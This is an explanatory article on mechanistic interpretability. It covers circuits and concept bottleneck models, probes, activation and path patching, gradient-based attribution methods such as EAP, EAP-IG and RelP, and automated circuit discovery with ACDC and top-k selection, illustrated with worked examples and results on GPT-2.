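# Circuit discovery and concept bottleneck models: explaining what a neural network computes and in which terms

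## What circuits and concepts are

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers write the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the final values or how the network solves the task, so a network can work well without anyone knowing how. Circuit discovery and concept bottleneck models are two responses to this problem. Circuit discovery searches a trained network for the small sub-network that performs a given function. A concept bottleneck model is a network designed to first predict properties that people have names for, such as "webbed feet" in a photograph of a bird, and then base its answer on those predictions.

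### The network as a graph

An image classifier uses layers of neurons to turn a picture's pixels into a score for each category it can recognise. A neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by its weights, adds up the products and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation for that picture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier called InceptionV1 and used its weights to work out what some of its neurons do. One neuron detects cars by responding when earlier neurons detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

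Most language models are transformers, which take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. For each position in the sequence, a transformer maintains a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as the token's embedding, a learned set of numbers that represents that token, and two kinds of component add to it in each layer. An attention head moves information between positions by computing how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and copying over a weighted mix of what those positions hold. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small network of neurons, transforms the information at a single position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every component reads from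 it and adds its result back in.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as layer $\ell$ receives it, and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. Repeating the two steps through all $L$ layers gives a plain sum:

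$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

The network then multiplies the final stream by a learned vector $W_y$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. The result, $h_L^\top W_y$, is the token's logit, a raw score that a final step converts into a probability. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and every head and MLP block contributes a term to it. Each component also affects the logit indirectly, because its output changes the input to later components.

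The network can therefore be drawn as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge connects two components if the earlier one's output can reach the later one's input. In a transformer, connected components may be many layers apart, since information stays in the residual stream unless some component cancels it. A component can be an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron, and the number of nodes depends on this choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares several fairly small language models, which have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are single neurons inside the MLP blocks.

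A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe performs a particular function. One of the best known is the induction circuit, which is also small. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later contains "Ada" again, with each name as one token. At the position of "Lovelace", an attention head in an early layer has added a record that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and copies the token there, which raises the logit of "Lovelace" as the next token. The later head depends on the earlier head's record, which is consistent with Elhage and colleagues finding induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

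### Which parts, and in which terms

The induction circuit shows which parts of the network compute an output. We also need concepts to explain the computation in human terms, for example to say whether the network called a bird a duck because it found webbed feet. A concept is a property a person can recognise and name, paired with the number in the network that should represent it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a concept as a variable the model computes with and a description for the human reader. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including those people have no name for.

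*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the two questions as opposite directions of search. A researcher can start from a network's components and look for their roles, or start from a role and look for the components that fill it. Starting from roles yields an answer in familiar words but limits the search to roles the researcher thought of. The paper mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A concept list of fins, scales and gills would miss this.

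Work on circuits began with image models. Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features, connected by weights to form circuits, and they called the proposal speculative. As one test, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it worked, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. A year later, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the approach to transformers. They studied very small ones, with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, partly because they had had much less success understanding MLP blocks.

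Work on concepts started with terms people already use. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) looked for human concepts inside networks that had not been trained on them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead trained networks to predict the concepts. Their motivating case was a radiologist who asks whether a network would still predict severe arthritis if it had not found a bone spur. In their design, a concept encoder maps the x-ray to concept scores, and a label predictor maps those scores to a grade of arthritis. The radiologist can therefore overwrite the bone-spur score and see the resulting grade. Systems for recognising faces and animals had used the same idea in 2009, but networks trained to predict the answer directly from the input soon became more accurate.

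The tool that Kim and colleagues introduced, the concept activation vector, works as follows. A user collects pictures that show the concept, say striped objects, and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer $l$. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ points straight across the boundary, from the random side to the striped side. To find out whether stripes matter for the category "zebra", Kim and colleagues computed how the zebra logit $h_{l,k}$ changes when the layer's activations $f_l(x)$ move slightly along that vector:

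$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

The concept's score for the category is the share of zebra pictures for which this quantity is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from one half. A vector can still represent a narrower concept than its name suggests. When they used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes.

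### How a label can mislead

The classifier in this procedure is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a probe on the final residual stream recovered the right answer in 73.9 percent of the cases where the model had answered incorrectly. Guessing would have succeeded about 2 percent of the time.

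Whether a probe can read a concept from a layer does not always show whether the network uses the concept there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another input, a method called activation patching, did not change the network's prediction. In the middle layers, the same kind of patching did change predictions, although probes recovered little about the count.

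*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares the features that a single probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. The probe reads truth or falsehood from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study broke these activations down into 16,384 learned features and ranked them by how heavily the probe weights each one and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to it. The top 100 of the two rankings shared 12 features, where chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13 percent of the model's answers. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. On statements not used for the ranking, the first two figures were closer, at about 12 and 8.5 percent, so the features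 that only the probe weights heavily do have some effect on the answer.

Labels also fail when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so the label "cat" would fit only some of the pictures that activate it. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle shape and found that the neuron instead detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

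The usual explanation is superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, a particular mix of neurons that represents one property. Olah and colleagues observed this spreading in InceptionV1, where one layer has the clean car detector that combines windows and wheels, and the next layer stores the information about cars in neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still separate the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A layer has room for the extra features because a space of $n$ dimensions, though it has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, has exponentially many that are nearly so.

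Neurons with several meanings make a network harder to analyze. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Many researchers now look for directions in activation space instead of single neurons, and these learned features also count as components. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network that has enough neurons for all its features.

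### Causal and semantic faithfulness

An explanation in concepts can thus be wrong about what a variable does or wrong about what it means. Madsen and colleagues separate the two. An explanation has causal faithfulness if it correctly predicts what happens to the output when someone changes the variables it names. Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the change in a logit that the explanation predicts, and $\Delta$ the change that appears when the network runs again with the altered variable. The prediction is good enough if

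$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. Madsen and colleagues also require that training has prepared the network for changes of this kind, since its reaction to values it has never met may reveal little about its normal working.

"Causal" here refers to causes inside the network. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model predicts arthritis partly from a score for swelling. Changing the score changes the prediction, whether or not swelling causes arthritis in a patient.

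An explanation is semantically faithful if the human description of each variable correctly describes what the variable encodes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Suppose this variable's score enters the logit for some word with a weight of 0.5. The explanation then predicts that raising the score by 2 will raise the logit by 1, and a second run confirms this exactly, so the explanation is causally faithful. But two match reports that differ only in whether the players are men or women can receive different scores, and a reader who trusts the label will attribute the difference in the output to sport. The explanation is not semantically faithful, because the variable carries information that its label leaves out, which researchers call leakage. A probe can fail in the opposite way, by putting an accurate label such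 as "true statement" on a direction that the network doesn't use.

The word "faithfulness" can mislead, because different groups of researchers use it for different measurements. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight published measures and argues that the term only partly specifies a relation between a model and an explanation, so each measure supplies the rest of the definition. *FACE* (2025), which presents a method for extracting concepts from networks, calls an explanation faithful if the concepts it highlights are the ones the network uses. It tests this by removing the most important concepts step by step and measuring how far accuracy drops.

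Researchers who study circuits use faithfulness in a different sense, to mean how closely a circuit approximates the behaviour of the entire network, as Sharkey and colleagues report. A circuit can be faithful in this sense without any human labels. The term circuit faithfulness avoids confusion with the other senses. It is the share of the full model's performance on a task that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Ablating a component means removing the information in it by setting its activations to zero, to an average or to values from another input.

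## Measuring what one component contributes

To find a circuit, researchers first have to measure how much each component contributes to the output. A probe cannot measure this, so they overwrite a component's activation while the network runs and record how the output changes.

### Activation patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", since John is giving the drink. This task, called indirect object identification, has become a standard test case for circuit methods.

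Activation patching needs a base input, such as this sentence, and a counterfactual input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally probable. It also needs a metric, often the logit difference: the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure then takes three forward passes, or runs of the network from input to output, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe:

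1. Run the network on the base input and record the logit difference and every component's activation.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input and record the same.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the counterfactual run. Later components compute as usual from the altered residual stream.

If the logit difference falls in the third run, the component carries information that differs between the two sentences and that the network uses to choose "Mary". The researcher repeats the third run for every component and averages the results over many pairs of sentences.

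Activation patching identifies different components depending on how the two inputs differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt reveals those that handle the language.

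Wang and colleagues used this to find out what information one group of heads passes on. These heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, "John". The average logit difference was 3.55 with the heads' normal activations and 2.45 with activations from sentences that had random names in the same positions. It was −0.99 with activations from sentences that had the same names but with the first two swapped, which means the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The heads therefore mainly carry the position of the repeated name, and to a lesser degree the name itself.

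A poorly chosen pair can hide a component. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from patching them. Head L5H5 (head 5 in layer 5, counting from zero), which belongs to a group that helps detect repeated names, ranked second when no name repeated in the counterfactual sentences. It dropped out of the top 26 when the counterfactuals only swapped the names.

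The measured contribution also depends on the metric. The logit difference suits transformers because each component adds a term to every logit, and therefore to the difference between any two. Contributions that raise both names equally, for example from a component that detects that some name should come next, cancel out. Probabilities are harder to interpret because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. Accuracy misses any contribution too small to change the top answer. The logit difference can also mislead. If the network gives the wrong name a much higher logit on the counterfactual input, a patch that simply damages the network moves the difference towards zero, which looks like partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals this error.

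### Removing and restoring

A researcher can remove a component's information from the base run, as above, or restore it in the counterfactual run. Let $Y(x)$ be the metric on the base input $x$, and $Y(x \mid M \leftarrow M(x'))$ the metric when component $M$ takes the value it has on the counterfactual input $x'$. The damage from removing the information is the natural indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_M = Y(x) - Y(x \mid M \leftarrow M(x'))$$

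The recovery from restoring it is the pure indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{PIE}_M = Y(x' \mid M \leftarrow M(x)) - Y(x')$$

"Indirect" refers to the part of the input's influence on the output that passes through $M$. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) treats the natural indirect effect as a measure of necessity and the pure indirect effect as a measure of sufficiency. The names vary between papers. Many interpretability researchers call the two directions noising and denoising, and Judea Pearl, who proposed the natural indirect effect in 2001, used "natural indirect effect" for the recovery.

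A network with only two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, shows how far the two effects can diverge:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_1 - h_2)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Both units, and therefore $y$, are 1 on the base input and 0 on the counterfactual input. On the base input, setting either unit alone to 0 gives $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 1$, so each natural indirect effect is 0, although setting both units to 0 lowers $y$ by 1. On the counterfactual input, setting either unit to 1 raises $y$ to 1, so each pure indirect effect is 1. The network behaves like a logical OR because one active unit is enough, so someone who only removed units one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

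Now consider a network that behaves like a logical AND:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

The output is again 1 on the base input and 0 on the counterfactual. Removing either unit gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$, which lowers the output by 1. Restoring either unit on the counterfactual input leaves the output at 0, so in this case a researcher who only restores units would miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the OR case to heads that work in parallel and can replace one another, and the AND case to a head that depends on an earlier one.

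Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the two effects always differ by an interaction term:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_M = \mathrm{PIE}_M + \mathrm{INT}_M$$

The interaction is −1 for each unit of the OR network and +1 for each unit of the AND network. When the metric is a smooth function of the residual stream, the interaction has the form

$$\mathrm{INT}_M = \delta_M^\top \, \bar{H} \, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the metric's average curvature (its matrix of second derivatives) in the region between the runs. The term vanishes if the component or its bypass stays the same, or if the later layers act linearly in that region.

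Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. Restoring the head L9H9, which copies the correct name to the output, raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.294. A gap like this can arise when backup heads take over from the missing one. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Removing them matters, but restoring them recovers almost nothing, because their output is of no use until later heads also receive the right information. A positive interaction does not prove that a head is part of an AND, because two heads that push the model towards the wrong name also have positive interactions.

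The choice of direction can therefore change which components a researcher finds. For a grammar task in which the two inputs differ by a single word, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the natural and pure indirect effects ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For indirect object identification in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. Researchers also test circuit methods on artificial transformers compiled from hand-written programs. In 99 of 129 such transformers, every interaction was practically zero, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained network.

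A large recovery also doesn't show that a component produces the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron restores the answer, because the neuron's stored activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

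### What replaces the missing activation

Zeros, averages and counterfactual values each rest on a different assumption about what the absence of information looks like.

Zero ablation relies on zero being a neutral value, which training does not ensure. If a component writes nearly the same vector on every input, later layers may have adapted to that vector, and deleting it can disrupt them even though it carries no information about the input. Hanna and colleagues relay the warning that zeros may lie outside a network's normal range, so that zeroing even unimportant components breaks the network.

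Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. This removes what varies between inputs but keeps what they all share, so the dataset must vary in the property under study. Later layers must also respond to the average as they would to an ordinary activation, although perhaps no single input produces it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the objection that replacing activations with either zeros or averages takes a network too far from activations it can actually have.

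Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another real input. The method relies on the two inputs differing in little besides the property under study, and it does not detect components that respond to both in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the politicians but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country, even though the network needs them for both prompts.

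The evidence on how much the choice of ablation matters is mixed. Hanna and colleagues consider averages a reasonable alternative to counterfactual values in practice. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and with averages. But Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the choice can change which circuit a method finds for the same model and task. General findings about circuits may therefore hold under several kinds of ablation even if the components of a particular circuit differ.

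### Patching a single connection

When a researcher patches a component, every later component can react. The measured effect therefore covers all routes from the component to the output. Suppose head A affects the output only through head B. Patching A gives the same kind of result as it would if A affected the output directly and B merely amplified the signal. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tells these cases apart by changing what one component receives from another and nothing else. To measure the connection from a sender to a receiver, they use four forward passes:

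1. Run the network on the counterfactual input and store the activations.
2. Run it on the base input and store the activations.
3. Run it on the base input with the sender at its counterfactual value and every other attention head frozen at its base value. Record the value that the receiver would now have, but do not let it affect the run.
4. Run it on the base input once more and overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value. Everything after the receiver computes as usual.

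The change in the logit difference in the fourth pass measures how much the connection contributes. Freezing the other heads prevents the effect from passing through them, but MLP blocks still recompute their outputs, so a route through an MLP block to the receiver counts as part of the connection. All connections share the first two passes, and each additional connection requires two more.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a stream. Written out in full, it computes

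$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own label yields

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$, a researcher sets $x_3$ to the counterfactual input and the other three to the base input. If the output stays the same over many pairs, the claim holds for those inputs.

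Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers. They scored each account on a scale where 100 percent means that the remaining paths reproduce the original network's loss (its prediction error) on every example, and 0 percent means that the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads. They began with a simple account, in which induction heads rely only on the early head's record and the tokens themselves, and it scored 28.2 percent. Some heads in the first layer also attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the token there. Adding these paths, and restricting the early head to the preceding token, raised the score to 48.6 percent. An explanation can therefore include the right heads but omit many of the connections they use.

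### Estimating the effects with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component and every pair of inputs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP blocks. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) finds 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron at each position separately. There are far fewer attention heads, but *Slaying the Hydra* reports that patching them exactly in Llama-3.1-8B took 97 minutes on the slowest of five tasks.

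Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these runs with a single backward pass. A backward pass computes the gradient of the metric for all activations at once, meaning how fast the metric changes when each activation moves slightly. Attribution patching assumes that this rate stays the same all the way from the base value to the counterfactual value:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_M \approx \big(M(x) - M(x')\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\right|_{x}$$

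The two activations come from one forward pass on each input, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component.

In the OR network, the ReLU receives $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ on the base input. The ReLU is flat there, so the gradient is 0 and both units score 0. These scores match the exact effect of removing either unit alone, but they don't show that removing both would lower the output by 1. In the AND network, the gradient is 1 and each unit correctly scores 1.

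Attribution patching can also be wrong about a single component. Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of missed components:

- **Saturation.** An attention head computes relevance by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. If nearly all its attention already goes to one token, small changes in a query or key have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change may still redirect the head.
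- **Cancellation.** A component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. A small error in one of the two estimates can then make the total look far smaller than it is. In two of the worst cases, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect.

To correct for saturation, Kramár and colleagues compute the changed attention exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two additional forward passes. To correct for cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

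Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, showed how to use it to find circuits. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, with $z_u$ and $z'_u$ the output of $u$ on the base and counterfactual inputs, the score is

$$\mathrm{EAP}(u, v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v}\right|_{x}$$

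where $\mathrm{in}_v$ is the input to $v$. Since this input is a sum of earlier outputs, all connections into $v$ share one gradient, and the cost remains two forward passes and one backward pass.

The scores only roughly estimate the exact effects. In a small transformer that completes descriptions of Python functions, they accounted for only 27 percent of the variance in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. Syed and colleagues traced the largest errors to the metric, which levels off between the base and counterfactual values while the estimate continues in a straight line. Ranking the connections by these scores still recovered circuits that people had found by hand about as well as a search with exact patching did, so the order of the scores can be useful even where their sizes are wrong.

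EAP also fails with one popular metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched network's output probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the base input is zero for every connection.

Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem of flat gradients with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. EAP-IG takes the gradient at several points between the two inputs and averages the results:

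$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u, v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

Each blend mixes the two inputs' token embeddings, since no text is halfway between "John" and "Sally". Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. The last blend is the base input, so the method needs $m + 1$ forward passes and $m$ backward passes. In six tasks on GPT-2 small, circuits built from EAP-IG scores reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as circuits built from EAP scores.

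In the OR network, suppose both units rise together from 0 to 1 as the blend moves from the counterfactual to the base input. The gradient for each unit is 1 over the first half of the blend and 0 over the second, so integrated gradients gives each unit a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both units. With five steps, the gradient is 1 at two of the five points, so each score is 0.4.

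Relevance patching (RelP) keeps to a single backward pass but changes what the pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho_M$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions:

$$\mathrm{RelP}(M) = \big(M(x) - M(x')\big)^\top \rho_M(x)$$

Relevance propagation starts from the output and distributes it backward over each layer's inputs according to their contributions, using rules intended to keep the total constant. Most of these rules treat part of a nonlinear step as a fixed number. For example, an attention head's weights and the divisor in the rescaling step before each layer stay at their base values. Many language models use the activation function $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and RelP holds $\Phi(z)$ fixed.

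Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both approximations with exact patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave what to whom. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention heads. RelP's rules depend on the network's architecture, so researchers have to choose them for each type of model. A good match on this task is also not enough to decide which method to use, since Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP often select different circuits.

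RelP does not solve the OR problem either. Its rule for activation functions, applied to a ReLU, keeps the unit off, as it is on the base input, so both $h_1$ and $h_2$ score 0. The table gives the score of each unit in the two networks and the computation needed to score $n$ components or connections on one pair of inputs.

| Method | Passes | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal (natural indirect effect) | $n + 2$ forward | 0 | 1 |
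| Exact restoration (pure indirect effect) | $n + 2$ forward | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with many steps | $m + 1$ forward, $m$ backward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 1 |

Integrated gradients detect the redundant units that removal misses. But they give the same score to two units that can replace each other as to two units that are both necessary, so you can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

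Kramár and colleagues recommend using a fast method only to decide which components to examine first. They then patch each component exactly, starting with the highest-scoring, to identify those with inflated scores. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to look for important ones that the fast method ranked too low, and use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they have missed.

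## Selecting the sub-network

After scoring individual components, a researcher still has to choose which components and connections to keep in the circuit. Whether one of them matters can depend on which others remain. Researchers first made these choices by hand, as in the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

### A circuit assembled by hand

The sentences in *Interpretability in the Wild* follow 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For 99.3 percent of the sentences, GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

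Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace these steps backwards from the output, finding first the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on to the early layers. At each stage they also checked what the new heads attend to and what they write. Three heads, which they called name movers, direct on average 59 percent of their attention from the last position to "Mary". To test whether these heads copy names in general, they computed what each would write if it attended only to a given name. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

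The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The table describes their roles in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
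| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, which also reveals where the first one is |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

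Wang and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour this circuit accounts for by mean-ablating every other attention head, as well as the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. They took the averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87 percent of the full model's performance. This figure concerns attention heads only, because the MLP blocks were left intact. The model cannot do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed.

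The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4 percent.

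### Removing connections one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced in 2023, automates the patching experiments. A person still chooses the task, the counterfactual inputs and the kind of component. The algorithm then prunes the network's graph $G$ down to a smaller graph $H$:

1. Start with $H$ equal to $G$, and store all activations on the counterfactual inputs.
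2. Go to the output node.
3. Take one connection into this node and replace what it carries with the counterfactual value. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Delete the connection for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

and otherwise restore it.

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the node's other incoming connections, then move to the next node towards the input.

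$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the inputs. A connection stays in the circuit only if deleting it changes the output distribution by at least the threshold $\tau$, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC tests each connection after the earlier deletions have taken effect, so the order matters. In the OR network from the previous section, where either of two units is enough, deleting the first connection doesn't change the output, so ACDC drops it. Deleting the second would now change the output, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but omits half of the mechanism. In the AND network, ACDC keeps both connections.

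In early tests, ACDC recovered parts of known circuits. On sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to a circuit that people had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. For indirect object identification, an eight-minute run on one GPU kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

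Those nine heads are sufficient for the task, but they include no negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative heads only by lowering the threshold from 0.0575 to about 0.004. The circuit then had 443 connections and included several heads that are not in the manual circuit.

Which method looks better also depends on the metric. Conmy and colleagues measured how well each method separates the connections in the manual circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For indirect object identification, ACDC scored 0.87 with the divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference, while a simple ranking of heads by their gradients scored 0.79 and 0.84. A pruned network can have a larger logit difference than the original, so pruning for a high value favours circuits that exaggerate the behaviour.

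The circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard, because people may have missed connections or included useless ones. Transformers compiled from programs avoid this problem, since their circuits are known. On two of them, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zero ablation but performed poorly with counterfactual values.

### Keeping the highest scores

Testing connections one at a time is slow. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports that ACDC needed between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per task on GPT-2 small. Top-k selection avoids this search by scoring all connections at once with a method such as EAP or EAP-IG, then keeping the $k$ highest. A single ranking yields circuits of every size.

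This approach has a weakness: it scores each connection with the rest of the network in its normal state, but a small circuit leaves out most of the network. Khadka compared ACDC with a greedy selection from EAP-IG scores, and required each circuit's divergence from the full network to be at least 90 percent lower than an empty circuit's. For the task about years, ACDC needed 84 connections and EAP-IG needed 100. For indirect object identification, ACDC needed 211 and EAP-IG needed 1,000. On a simple syllogism, ACDC needed 108, and EAP-IG did not reach the target with 3,000.

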